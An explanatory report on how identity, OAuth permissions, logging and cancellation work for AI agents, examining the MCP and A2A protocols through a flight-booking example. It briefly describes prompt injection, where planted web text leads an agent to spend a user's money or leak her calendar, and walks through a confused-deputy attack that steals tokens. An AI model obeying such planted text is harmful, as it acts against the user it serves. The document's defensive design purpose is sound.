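# Identity, permission, logging and stop mechanisms for AI agents on the web

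## What services need from AI agents that act for people

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions toward a goal. Agents now browse websites, fill in forms, buy goods, call other companies' software and hand work to other agents, and they do much of this over web protocols designed for people using browsers. In July 2026 Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, reported that more than 50% of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700%, according to Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026). The 50% figure includes search crawlers and every other kind of bot. Engineers, companies and governments have proposed four kinds of mechanism to govern agent traffic: proof of the caller's identity, limits on what the caller may do, records of what it did, and signals that stop it.

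Even a small purchase requires identity, permission, logging and stop mechanisms. Ana tells her agent to book a flight for at most $500. The agent searches, picks an airline, and uses a second agent, run by a different company, to choose the seat. Ana is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agents act. The company that runs an agent's software is its operator, so this booking has two operators. The airline's website is the service that receives their requests. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* (2026) compares AI agents to estate agents and insurance brokers, who work with incomplete information and may unintentionally act against a client's interest.

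An ordinary web request gives the airline very little to go on. It contains the address of a page, the network address of the sender, a line of text in which the sending software names itself, and perhaps a cookie from an earlier login. From these the airline cannot tell:

- Whose software is calling. The sender can write anything in the name line, including the name of a common browser, and the network address may belong to a data centre that thousands of customers share.
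- For whom it is calling. Cloudflare explains this gap with a human assistant, Ezra, who runs errands for four clients, in a comparison that Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026) recounts. A shop cannot prove which client authorised a disputed purchase, because it only dealt with Ezra. A bank that catches one client guessing passwords can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three.
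- Within what limits. The $500 exists only in the instruction that Ana typed to her agent. Nor does the airline know that the seat agent may pick a seat but has no authority to change the flight.
- Whom to contact to stop it. If the seat agent goes wrong and starts holding and releasing seats every second, the airline can block a network address. It has no way to reach the operator who could switch the agent off.

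Each gap calls for a primitive, a basic protocol function that engineers can build on. Identity covers whose software is calling and, if someone has linked the software to a person, whom it is calling for. Permission puts Ana's limits into a form that the airline can check. Stop gives the airline, the operators and Ana a way to end what the agents are doing. Logging matters later. Suppose the fare is $470, the seat agent adds a $60 seat with extra legroom, and Ana disputes the $530 total a week afterwards. Without a record of which agent asked for what, and on whose authority, the airline and Ana have only their competing accounts.

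Other sources give similar lists. Sharif, in a proposed framework for agent identity, writes that today's internet protocols leave three questions about an agent's action unanswered: which agent performed it, whether the agent had authority to, and whether anyone else can verify the evidence. These questions cover identity, permission and logging, but not stopping the agent. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act defines a user's agent as one that acts in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner" (described in Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* finds the same four demands in recent official guidance, under the names of verified identity, least privilege, audit trail and kill switch. Zuplo sells software that sits between agents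 and services, so it has a commercial interest in that reading.

### Protocols, signatures and access tokens

A protocol is a set of rules for which messages can be exchanged, what each must contain, and how the receiver should answer. HTTP, the web's protocol, lets any browser fetch a page from any website. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Agent Protocols Tech Tree* describes an open protocol as a shared language that lets separate software projects work together or compete. It adds that nobody could force anyone to use the internet's early standards; people adopted them because they wanted to take part. Adoption is also voluntary for newer agent protocols, such as MCP (Model Context Protocol), which agents use to call tools and services, and A2A (Agent2Agent), which they use to give each other tasks. A protocol can define a field for Ana's spending limit, but it cannot make an operator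 fill it in or an airline read it.

A government also could not regulate all agents by imposing rules on one company. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab calls agents a technique, like calculus, rather than a service. Anyone with a language model, a simple control loop and a few tools can build one, and some capable models run on a private computer.

Most proposals for identity rely on digital signatures, which let the airline check which key holder sent a request and whether anyone altered it on the way. The operator of Ana's agent generates two linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. To sign a request, the operator's software runs the text through a hash function, which condenses any text into a number of fixed length called the digest. Changing a single character of the text produces a very different digest. The software then combines the digest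 with the private key to produce the signature. The airline computes the digest of the request it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that digest.

In RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the public key is a pair of numbers *n* and *e*, and the private key is a number *d*. The signature for a digest *h* is *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The airline checks that *s*^*e* mod *n* equals *h*. With toy values *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a digest of 4 gives 4^7 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, so the signature is 16. The airline computes 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, and the request passes. If someone had changed seat 14C to 2A in transit, the digest would almost certainly no longer be 4, and the check would fail. With real digests, the chance of a match is negligible.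 Anyone can recover *d* in this example by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real RSA keys use an *n* of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor in a useful time on existing computers. Real systems also pad the digest before signing it.

A valid signature proves possession of a key. The airline also needs a trustworthy list that connects keys with names, to learn that the key belongs to a particular operator, and a time or one-off number inside the signed text, to rule out a copy of an earlier request. Even when it has the correct name, the airline must still decide whether to allow access. Reyzelman (2026) writes in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity layer will show a service who is making a request but won't settle whether to accept it.

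The web already has a protocol for that decision, OAuth 2.0, which is used when a person allows an app to read their calendar. Without it, Ana would have to give her agent her airline password, which would give the agent access to everything in her account until she changed it. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a credential that the agent sends with each request to show what Ana has allowed. If the airline supports OAuth, the exchange works as follows.

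1. Ana's agent sends her browser to the airline's authorization server, the component that issues tokens. The request names the agent software and the scope it wants, meaning the set of actions that the token will permit, for instance searching and booking.
2. Ana logs in there, so that her password goes to the airline alone. She reads the list of actions and agrees.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the agent's software with a short-lived code. The software exchanges the code for an access token.
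4. The agent attaches the token to its requests. For each one, the booking system checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired, and that its scope covers the action. If any check fails, the system refuses.

A token often expires after minutes or hours. Ana can also revoke it without changing her password, and the airline will then stop accepting it.

This covers much of the permission problem, but not all of Ana's instruction. A scope is usually a short label such as "bookings.write", with no place for a price ceiling unless the airline defines one. An ordinary token also works for whoever holds it. If Ana's agent passes its token to the seat agent, the airline cannot tell that there are two callers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that an OAuth token cannot link the work of sub-agents to the agent that created them, or one agent's activity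 across several services. Sharif objects that the design of HTTP and OAuth assumes a person who logs in at the start of a session and supervises what follows. *AAuth-Protocol* (2026) adds that conventional software has its permissions settled before its first request, whereas agents discover services as they go and may need a decision in the middle of a task, long after the user has left. Sharif's document and *AAuth-Protocol* are both Internet-Drafts, which are working papers that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols. They are not standards. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) takes the more conservative course of building on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login layer on top of OAuth.

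### Why well-trained agents still need outside checks

Chan and colleagues use the term system-level intervention for anything that changes the agent itself, such as training it to follow instructions or hardening it against attack. They consider this work useful but insufficient. Developers have not found a way to make models reliably resistant to hostile input. In a prompt injection attack, a web page contains planted text that the model mistakes for an instruction, and an agent that behaved well in every test may then spend its user's money for somebody else. Training also doesn't help against an operator who intends harm. A company deciding whether to deal with an agent therefore wants more than the developer's assurance. It may want a certificate, insurance, or a legal person who answers for the agent.

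A further proposal is agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that mediate and influence how agents affect their surroundings. The proposal's model is HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, without which online shopping could hardly have grown as it did. Infrastructure can also strengthen the incentive to train agents well. Browsers flag websites that lack HTTPS, and a certification system could similarly warn services and other agents to avoid an agent that lacks certain safeguards, which would give its developer a reason to add them.

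They describe three functions for this infrastructure. The first, attribution, ties actions and properties to a particular agent, its user or another responsible party. This could let the airline confirm that the seat agent works for Ana's agent and that a legal person is responsible for both. The airline would not need to learn Ana's name, because an intermediary could hold it and release it only in cases such as legal action.

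Shaping interactions covers ways for others to constrain an agent while it works. One is an agent channel, a separate entrance for agent traffic. The airline could close this channel in an emergency and keep its website open to people. Another is an oversight layer, which detects actions that need review and lets someone intervene. It could hold the $60 seat purchase until Ana approved a total of $530.

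Incident reports and rollbacks would help detect and remedy harm. Incident reports would gather information from services and other agents, which matters most for agents on private computers that no company monitors. Rollbacks would void or undo an action, such as the purchase of the seat. Some harm can't be undone, and Chan and colleagues warn that easy reversal could make developers and users careless, because the consequences of their mistakes would fall on whoever runs the rollback.

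These functions do not correspond one to one with the four primitives. Closing an agent channel is a stop, but it belongs under shaping interactions. A rollback does more than any stop, because ending the seat agent's task does not return the $60.

The 2025 paper *Infrastructure for AI Agents* catalogues proposals and open questions but tests none of the proposals. Several of its own examples give reasons for caution. Agent identifiers are of little use until other parties recognise them, although an oversight layer helps even a lone adopter. Certificates can mislead. Websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one. Weak protocols can also become permanent. The protocol that steers traffic between the internet's networks lets any network claim a route to any other, and in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider that meant to block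 YouTube only in Pakistan took it down worldwide. Networks have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version. In August 2026, Hadfield and colleagues wrote that the infrastructure to identify, track and control today's agents was still lacking, but this is hardly an independent check because Hadfield is also a senior author of the 2025 paper.

Outside checks can't catch every mistake an agent makes. Suppose Ana's agent books a $480 flight for the wrong Tuesday. The signature is valid, the token is in order and the price is under the ceiling, so every check passes and the airline has no way to know about the error. Ana might catch it if she looks at the booking, and a competent agent would have avoided it. Chan and colleagues therefore present training and infrastructure as complements.

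### The traffic-light comparison

To explain the difference between the two, Chan and colleagues turn to road safety. Driver training corresponds to training the agent. Traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and camera-enforced speed limits correspond to infrastructure. (Data Science Dojo's *Graduated autonomy for AI agents* uses "traffic-light model" for something unrelated, the sorting of an agent's actions into green, yellow and red levels of risk.)

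The things on that list work in different ways. A roundabout slows every car, whatever the driver intends, because the kerb is in the way. A speed camera leaves the driver free to speed, but it photographs the number plate, and a registry links the plate to an address where the fine can be sent. A traffic light cannot physically stop a car, and without enforcement it would be only advisory. Drivers stop at red partly to avoid a collision and partly because the police can identify them, courts can fine them or take away their licences, and a patrol car can eventually block the road.

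Most systems for tracing an AI agent to a responsible person are still proposals. Hadfield and colleagues describe an identifier that would work like a licence plate. It would mean little by itself, but a registry could trace it to a responsible legal person on request. The Berkman Klein Center's *Building the Infrastructure of the Agentic Age* (2026) describes a March 2026 workshop where it was still a question for discussion whether agents should have licence plates at all, and with how much anonymity.

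The comparison also fails when an agent has to be stopped, because an agent, unlike a driver, has no body. Agents can also copy themselves, split and merge, which *How to Count AIs* gives as a reason the law will struggle to establish which AI did something. If the seat agent is running as forty copies, halting one leaves the other thirty-nine running. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that can follow an agent through such changes, whether it exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

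It matters whether a proposed control is a signal or a check at an enforcement point. A signal works only if the receiver chooses to comply. An enforcement point is a component outside the agent's control that checks requests and can refuse them. The difference shows when an agent ignores the control. For example, a website owner can use a file named robots.txt to list pages that crawlers should leave alone, but a crawler that ignores the file still gets the pages unless something else blocks it. An enforcement point that checks access tokens, however, will refuse a request whose token has expired.

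The same rule can take either form. If Ana types "at most $500" to her agent, the limit is a signal, and it fails if the model misreads it or a planted instruction overrides it. If she instead gives the agent a card number that her bank has capped at $500 in total, the bank declines the $60 seat after the $470 fare, regardless of what either agent was trying to do.

Signals are easy to provide, and they help the many operators who would comply if they knew the rules. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which website owners would state what agents may do on their sites. Its survey of existing tools treats blocking malicious agents as a separate job for firewalls and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from software. Problems arise when a service treats a signal as proof. Amazon, in its dispute with Meta over a shopping agent, requires agents to identify themselves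 with a line of text in their requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* likens this to asking people to state their names at an unmonitored door. The article recommends a gateway that checks each agent's permissions before a request reaches the service, arguing that nobody can rely on an agent to limit itself.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, describes what such a check could involve. For every consequential request, the service would verify the operator's signature, confirm that the person's permission covers this exact action and is still in force, and then apply its own limits. It would ask the person again before anything unusual or irreversible. The service would then issue a receipt if the request passes, or refuse it and give a reason. Loosemore argues that these checks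 protect the service even when an attacker has hijacked the agent. This is true only for actions outside the permission. A hijacked agent could still buy a useless $499 ticket if the permission covered the purchase.

An agent that works inside Ana's own browser after she has logged in is harder to handle. It sends her cookie and no signature, so the airline may be unable to tell it from Ana. If the airline refused all unsigned requests, it would shut out Ana as well as her agent. Loosemore proposes attaching controls to the action, whoever performs it: a spending cap, a confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo.

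An enforcement point also controls only the requests that pass through it. The airline can refuse everything the seat agent sends and revoke a token that it issued. It can also ask the agent to cancel the task, but that request is only a signal. The agent may still send requests to other airlines. Suspending the agent, meaning halting its software from outside, requires someone who controls the machines it runs on, normally the operator. An airline that cannot tell whose software is calling does not know which operator to ask.

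## Model Context Protocol: agents calling tools and services

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that lets AI applications call outside tools, for example to search flights, read files or query a database. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. The current revision came out on 28 July 2026 and replaced the one from 25 November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

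The MCP specification, like many internet specifications, uses capitalized words to show how binding each rule is. A MUST applies to everyone who claims to follow the specification. A SHOULD is a recommendation that developers may ignore for a good reason, and a MAY is optional. Many of the controls that would protect Ana or the airline are SHOULDs. The airline usually can't see whether the software at the other end follows even the MUSTs.

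### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application Ana uses. It runs the AI model or connects to it. Inside the host, a client manages the connection to one server. Model Context Protocol (2025) notes that a host can run several clients. The server is a program that offers tools. An airline might run an MCP server with two tools, search_flights and book_flight. Servers can also supply documents and ready-made prompts, according to AAIF, a Linux Foundation project.

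The client first requests the list of tools from the server. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description and the inputs it takes, such as a date and a destination. The host passes the list to the model, which picks a tool. The client then sends the server a call with the tool's name and the inputs.

Some servers run on Ana's own computer. The host starts these local servers and exchanges text with them directly, and they read their credentials from the environment they run in, for instance a key stored in the computer's settings. Other servers, like the airline's, are remote and use HTTP. MCP's authorization rules cover only these remote servers.

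### A protected call, step by step

Authorization is optional in MCP, even over HTTP, so a server may answer anyone who connects. The airline can protect its server by following the OAuth-based sequence in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026).

1. Ana's client calls search_flights without a token. The server refuses with the status code 401. Its reply contains the address of a metadata file and should also name the scope that the call needs, say "flights:search".
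2. The client downloads the metadata file, which every protected server must publish. The file shows which authorization server issues tokens for the airline. A further file, from the authorization server, lists the addresses for logging in and for collecting a token.
3. The client needs an ID. In the method that the specification now prefers, the ID is a web address where the maker of the client software publishes a short description of it. The authorization server fetches the description.
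4. The client generates a random secret *v* and computes its hash, *c* = SHA-256(*v*). It opens Ana's browser at the login page and sends along *c*, the scope, and the address of the airline's MCP server. Ana logs in and consents.
5. The browser returns to the client with a one-time code and, usually, the name of the authorization server that issued it. If the name is there, the client must compare it with the one it noted before sending Ana to log in, so that it does not hand the code to an impostor.
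6. The client sends the code and *v* to the authorization server, which computes SHA-256(*v*), checks that the result equals *c*, and issues an access token. A thief who intercepted the code would not have *v* and could not work it out from *c*.
7. The client repeats the call with the token attached. The airline's server checks that the token is valid, covers the search, and was meant for this server. It then runs search_flights and returns the results.

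The maintainers added an authorization framework in March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In June 2025 they began to require the server's address in step 4, to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Without the address, Ana's client might present its airline token to a weather server, whose operator could use the token to book flights.

Tying the token to one MCP server works only if the authorization server supports the feature. Even without that support, the client must send the MCP server's address, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the airline's MCP server to reject any token unless it can verify that the token was meant for it.

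### What the server learns about the caller

Each request should carry the name of the client software. The client fills in this field itself and nobody checks it, so it is no more reliable than the User-Agent header in an ordinary web request.

The client ID is stronger evidence. When the ID is a web address, the description published there proves control of a domain. But Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a gap for clients that run on the user's computer. These usually collect the one-time code at "localhost", which means "this machine". A malicious program on Ana's computer can give a well-known client's web address as its own ID, listen at localhost and collect the code when Ana approves. Her consent page shows the well-known client's name. The authorization server must also display where the code will go, but that would be "localhost" for the real client too.

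The airline learns more about Ana, because she logged in at its authorization server and the token represents her account. A client acting on its own behalf can get a token without any user, so the airline gets no such information about it.

The protocol does not identify the calling agent to the server. Suppose Ana runs two agents in the same host, one for her holiday and one for work travel. Both can reach the airline with the same client ID, account and token. The July 2026 revision also removed session IDs, so nothing in the protocol itself links one request to the next. A server can issue a handle, such as a basket number, which the model sends back with later calls, but the handle identifies the basket, not the agent. If the work agent misbehaves, the airline may have to block the holiday agent as well.

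### Scopes and human confirmation

The airline defines its own scopes. MCP has no common vocabulary for them, and the labels in its examples, such as "files:read" and "files:write", are coarse.

A client can start with few scopes and request more as it needs them. Ana's token covers only "flights:search", so when her agent calls book_flight, the server should refuse with the code 403 and name the missing scope, "flights:book". The client then sends Ana back to the authorization server for a token with both scopes. The MCP term for this is step-up authorization. It lets the airline ask for consent again before an agent uses its riskier tools. Each time, the client should request all its earlier scopes plus the new one, so after a search, a booking and a seat change, the token covers all three, even if the next call is only a search. The server therefore doesn't have to keep track of what each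 client already has, but a thief who steals the token late in the task gets more access.

Ana's $500 limit could fit into this scheme with some work. A server may choose the required scope based on a call's inputs, so an airline could accept "flights:book-under-500" for a $470 fare and require a different scope for fares over the limit. If Ana had granted only the first scope, the server would refuse a $530 total. It would not stop two $470 bookings unless the airline also kept a running total. Each airline would also have to define its own scope name, and Ana would have to understand it.

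If the server's first refusal names no scope, the client should request every scope in the server's published list. *Security Best Practices* defends this because a general-purpose client doesn't know enough to choose, whereas the authorization server and the user can decide at the consent page. The same document warns that users decline requests with too many scopes, and it calls publishing every possible scope a common mistake. The fallback is therefore safe only if the airline keeps its published list short.

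Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends human confirmation but does not require it. There SHOULD always be a person who can deny a tool call, and applications SHOULD show confirmation prompts, but the protocol prescribes no particular way for users and tools to interact. A host that books Ana's flight without asking her can still conform to MCP, and the airline cannot tell whether the host asked her.

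*Tools* requires (MUST) servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. It only recommends (SHOULD) that clients ask the user before sensitive operations, show the user the inputs before sending them, and keep a record of tool use. So most of the protection that Ana would notice depends on whether the developer of her host chose to implement it.

A host that asks for approval only before dangerous calls has to know which calls are dangerous. Since March 2025, servers have been able to label a tool as read-only or destructive. A malicious server could label a tool that deletes files as read-only, so clients must treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server.

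### Diagnostic messages and audit records

MCP's logging feature is for debugging. A server can send the client messages such as "connection failed", each with one of eight severity levels from "debug" to "emergency". Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) allows these messages for a request only if the client asked for them in that request, and the server may still send none.

Ana could not rely on these messages as an audit record in a dispute over the $60 seat. They must not contain information that identifies a person. The client may keep or discard them, and no signature protects them against later editing.

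The maintainers have deprecated the protocol's logging feature and can remove it in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. According to the documentation for the official Python toolkit, "nothing in-protocol replaces it". Developers are expected to write to ordinary log files instead or use OpenTelemetry, a separate set of open tools for recording what software does.

MCP recommends that clients log tool use "for audit purposes". It doesn't specify a format or how long to keep the log, and it gives neither the airline nor Ana a right to see it. The current revision also documents where to put OpenTelemetry's trace identifiers in a request. If Ana's host and the airline both stored the same identifier, which neither is required to do, an investigator could match the host's record of the model choosing a seat with the airline's record of selling it.

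### Cancelling a call

When Ana presses "stop" while her agent is booking through a remote server, the client closes the connection on which it is waiting for the answer, and the server MUST treat this as a cancellation. With a local server, the client sends a short message with the request's number and, optionally, a reason. Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), the server SHOULD then stop working on the request. It MAY ignore a cancellation message if it doesn't recognise the number, has already finished, or cannot cancel that request, and each server determines which requests it cannot cancel.

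Cancelling a request does not undo what has already happened. If the airline charged Ana's card just before the signal arrived, she has bought the ticket. The server sends no acknowledgement, and the client SHOULD ignore any late answer, which might be the booking confirmation. According to Model Context Protocol, with the official Ruby toolkit the calling program gets a "cancelled" error regardless of the order in which the messages reached the server. Ana's screen could therefore show "cancelled" for a ticket she has paid for.

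If Ana's train enters a tunnel during the booking and her connection drops, the server treats this as a cancellation, just as if she had pressed stop. Until July 2026, a client could reconnect and pick up the interrupted answer, but it must now send the request again as a new one. If the first booking had already gone through, Ana may end up with two tickets unless the server makes the operation idempotent, meaning that a repeat has no further effect. An airline could do this by refusing to sell the same basket twice. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency.

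MCP has no message the airline can use to tell the host that the seat agent should halt. Only clients may cancel tool calls, and a server MUST NOT send the cancellation message except to close a subscription to updates. In the current revision, servers can also no longer initiate requests to clients. The airline can still refuse the agent's calls or have its token revoked, though revocation may take time to work.

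### Long tasks and questions to the user

Some tool calls take too long for the client to wait on an open connection, so an optional extension lets the server reply with a task number instead of a result. The client then checks from time to time whether the task is working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled.

To stop a task, the client sends a separate cancel request. The server must acknowledge it, but Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* calls cancellation "cooperative" and does not require the server to stop the work. The task may continue after the acknowledgement and finish as "completed". The client may delete its own record of the task as soon as it sends the request. If Ana's agent had asked a travel company to book ten hotel rooms, the company could acknowledge her cancellation and still book all ten, and her host might never check again. The extension also does not require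 the server to stop the work when the task's time limit passes, although the server may then mark the task as failed and delete the record.

Servers can also pause a call to ask a question. The airline's server might answer the booking call with the status "input_required" and the question "The total is $530 including a $60 seat. Continue?" The host shows this to Ana, and the client sends the original call again with her answer. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains that before July 2026 the server asked by calling back to the client while still working on the original call. The server no longer has to hold a connection open while Ana thinks.

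This puts the decision at an enforcement point, because the airline can leave the booking unfinished until an answer comes. But the airline receives the word "accept" from Ana's host, with no proof that Ana chose it. A careless host could let the model answer. MCP also allows a server to send the user to a web page, where the airline could ask Ana directly.

### The confused deputy problem

A confused deputy is a trusted program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. In MCP it can be a proxy server, which connects clients to some other company's service. Suppose a trip planner runs an MCP server that reads users' calendars through a calendar company. The calendar company knows the planner by a single fixed client ID, whichever client the user has. *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can exploit this:

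1. Ana connects her own client to the trip planner. The calendar company asks for her consent, she agrees, and the company stores a cookie in her browser so that it need not ask about the planner again.
2. An attacker registers a client of his own with the planner and gives his own website as the place to send codes. He then sends Ana a link.
3. Ana clicks. Her browser sends the cookie to the calendar company, which sees a request from the planner and skips the consent page.
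4. The calendar company sends its code to the planner. The planner issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's website.
5. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and reads Ana's calendar through the planner.

The planner is the deputy here. The calendar company was right to trust it, and Ana had consented to the planner but not to the attacker's client.

MCP's main rule against this attack is to require consent for each client. The planner MUST keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending anyone on to the calendar company. Its own consent page MUST show the client's name, the scopes, and the address that will receive the code. In step 3, Ana would then see an unfamiliar client and address, but she could still click "approve". The July 2026 revision also deprecates the open form of registration that the attacker uses in step 2, but leaves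 it available for older authorization servers.

The specification also forbids "token passthrough". The planner MUST NOT accept a token meant for another service, and it MUST NOT forward the token that Ana's client gave it. To read her calendar, it needs a separate token from the calendar company's authorization server. If it passed tokens along, the calendar company's logs could show requests that seem to come from somebody else, and a thief with a stolen token could use the planner to extract data.

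The rules cover how programs handle codes and tokens, but they give much less protection when the confused deputy is the AI model itself, as in a prompt injection attack. If planted text on a hotel's web page makes Ana's agent copy her calendar into a booking form, the agent still reads the calendar from the right server, with a valid token and within the token's scope. MCP's remaining defences are that clients SHOULD check tool results before giving them to the model and SHOULD show Ana what they are about to send.

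### Why the maintainers leave controls to developers

Van Gent (2026) states the maintainers' reasoning most clearly in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, the proposal that retired the logging feature. He writes that the specification is meant to stay minimal because each additional feature creates more work for everyone who builds a client or a server, makes the protocol harder to learn and slows its development. For logging, he adds that mature tools already do the job better. *Authorization* similarly explains that MCP adopts only part of the OAuth standards to keep the protocol simple while still making it secure and interoperable.

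This is a good argument for a protocol that serves very different tools. A weather program running on Ana's own computer doesn't need a login page, and she would soon find it tedious to approve each lookup. The argument is weaker for purchase records. OpenTelemetry can collect them, but it does not require the airline and the maker of Ana's host to keep them or share them with each other. Van Gent's proposal treats logging as a debugging aid and does not discuss audit.

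*MCP's Auth Hardening*, written by the security vendor Tigera shortly before the July release, supports the new authorization rules but argues that agent identity, authorization of each request, delegation and audit remain outside the specification. This is overstated for per-request authorization, because a protected server must check the token on every request. But the paper is right that the check covers only the token and its scope. The airline and Ana's host are left to judge whether a particular booking makes sense for her.

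Developers may also neglect the binding rules. WorkOS (2026) claims that many still don't check that a token was meant for their server, but it gives no sample or count, and it sells authorization software to such developers. A server that skips this check still works normally with honest clients, so its developer may not notice the mistake until someone presents a token stolen from another service.

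## Agent2Agent: agents giving tasks to other agents

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for giving a task to an AI agent that another company may run. Ana's agent could use MCP to search the airline's flights and A2A to ask the seat agent for a seat. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026) reports that Google launched A2A in April 2025 and that more than 150 organizations support it, but it doesn't report how many use it. Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation on 23 June 2025, according to TechTarget's *Big vendors back Linux Foundation agentic workflows project*.

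A2A version 1.0.0 came out in March 2026 and the current version, 1.0.1, in May, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). AGNTCY is a Linux Foundation project that builds identity tools for agents, so it has an interest in pointing out what A2A lacks.

The agent that hands over a task is the client, and the agent that does the task is the server. One agent can be both. For example, the seat agent is a server to Ana's agent, and it is also a client if it asks a payment agent to charge her card.

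### The Agent Card

Ana's agent first needs the seat agent's Agent Card, a file that describes the agent to possible clients. The seat agent's operator can publish the card at a standard address on its domain. The A2A specification requires the card to give the agent's name, a description, a version number, the addresses where it accepts requests, the formats it handles and a list of its skills, such as "show seat map" and "book seat".

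Naming the company behind the agent is optional, so the seat agent could have a valid card that doesn't identify its operator. The card also has no field for an emergency contact, which the airline would need to get a runaway agent switched off.

Signatures are optional too. Before signing its card, an operator puts the text into a canonical form, with a fixed order and layout, so that both sides compute the same digest. AGNTCY notes that the signature lets a client confirm that the card came from the domain it claims. The signature doesn't show whether the seat agent chooses seats well. It is most useful when Ana's agent gets the card from a directory rather than from the operator's own website.

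The card can declare which credentials the server accepts. There are five kinds:

- an API key, a secret string that the server's operator gives to each customer;
- a standard HTTP login, such as a password or a token;
- an OAuth 2.0 access token;
- a login through OpenID Connect;
- mutual TLS, in which both sides of an encrypted connection present certificates.

Each skill can have its own requirements. The seat agent's card could require an ordinary token for showing the seat map and a token with the scope "seats:book" for buying a seat. The agent may also offer a longer card, which lists more skills, to clients that have logged in.

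A2A does not issue these credentials. According to AGNTCY, when agents from different companies work together, someone usually has to register each agent with each partner and exchange a secret. The web-address client IDs that MCP now prefers could remove that step.

The card describes only the server. Ana's agent doesn't need a card to send a task, so the seat agent learns about its caller from the credential and whatever the caller writes.

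### The life of a task

The client starts by sending a message. The server may answer a simple question directly, or it may create a task and give it an ID. The task then moves through the following states. (The specification also has a value for a state that is unknown.)

| State | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| submitted | The server has acknowledged the task. | Work, a wait or an end |
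| working | The server is doing the task. | A wait or an end |
| input-required | The server needs more information. | More work or an end |
| auth-required | The server needs a credential or an approval. | More work or an end |
| completed | The task has succeeded. | Nothing |
| failed | The task has ended with an error. | Nothing |
| canceled | The task has ended early after a cancellation. | Nothing |
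| rejected | The server has declined the task, at the start or later. | Nothing |

Ana's seat could take this route:

1. Her agent reads the seat agent's card, obtains a token and sends the message "Book an aisle seat near the front", with the booking reference. The server creates a task, which is "submitted" and then "working".
2. The seat agent finds no free aisle seat in the first ten rows. The task moves to "input-required" with a question: would row 14 do? Ana's agent says yes in a new message that carries the task's ID.
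3. Seat 14C costs $60. The seat agent has no permission to add a charge to Ana's booking, so the task moves to "auth-required". Ana's agent cannot grant this permission and asks Ana.
4. Ana approves. The seat agent receives a credential for the purchase, and the task returns to "working".
5. The seat agent buys the seat. The task is "completed", and the confirmation comes back as an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task.

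The task would have "failed" if the airline's booking system had crashed, and the seat agent could have "rejected" it if the agent did not work with that airline. Once a task has ended, the server accepts no more messages for it, so if Ana later wants a window seat, her agent has to start a new task.

By default, the server replies to the first message only when the task ends or needs something from the client. The client can instead ask for an immediate reply and then check the task from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or have the server send updates to an address the client chooses.

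In step 3, Ana's agent might be doing a task for another agent, such as a general assistant that plans her whole trip. Ana's agent could then put its own task into "auth-required" too, and the request would travel up the chain until it reached a person. A2A's *Life of a Task* already listed "auth-required" in July 2025, although AGNTCY presents it as new in version 1.0.

A2A defines how an agent requests approval, but not what the approval allows. Ana's "yes" could cover seat 14C, any seat up to $60 or every later purchase for the trip. The working draft of the specification, which AGNTCY quotes, leaves the scope, validity and revocation of an approval to the server's developer, the issuer of the credential or an extension of the protocol. The draft does prohibit a server from treating the move to "auth-required" as permission for anything, and from assuming that a credential for one step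 also covers later messages in the same task.

### What the seat agent learns about Ana

No field in an A2A message names the original principal. Each message has a role, either "user" or "agent". The role "user" only means that the message came from the client, so a message that Ana's agent wrote without her knowledge also has that role.

The credential may reveal more. If Ana logged in at the seat agent's authorization server, the token can represent her account. If her agent's operator uses one API key of its own for all its customers, the key identifies the operator but not Ana. The payment agent, one step further away, may receive only the seat agent's credential. Neither MCP nor A2A defines cryptographically verifiable delegation chains, according to an Internet-Draft on agent communication (Sarker, 2026).

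Agent2Agent has no field for Ana's $500 limit either. Her agent knows that the fare was $470, so it could write "spend at most $30" in its message or put the number in the message's optional metadata, but either would be only a signal. The purchase stopped at step 3 because the seat agent lacked a permission. A seat agent that already had a general permission to sell seats could have gone straight to "completed", bringing the total to $530.

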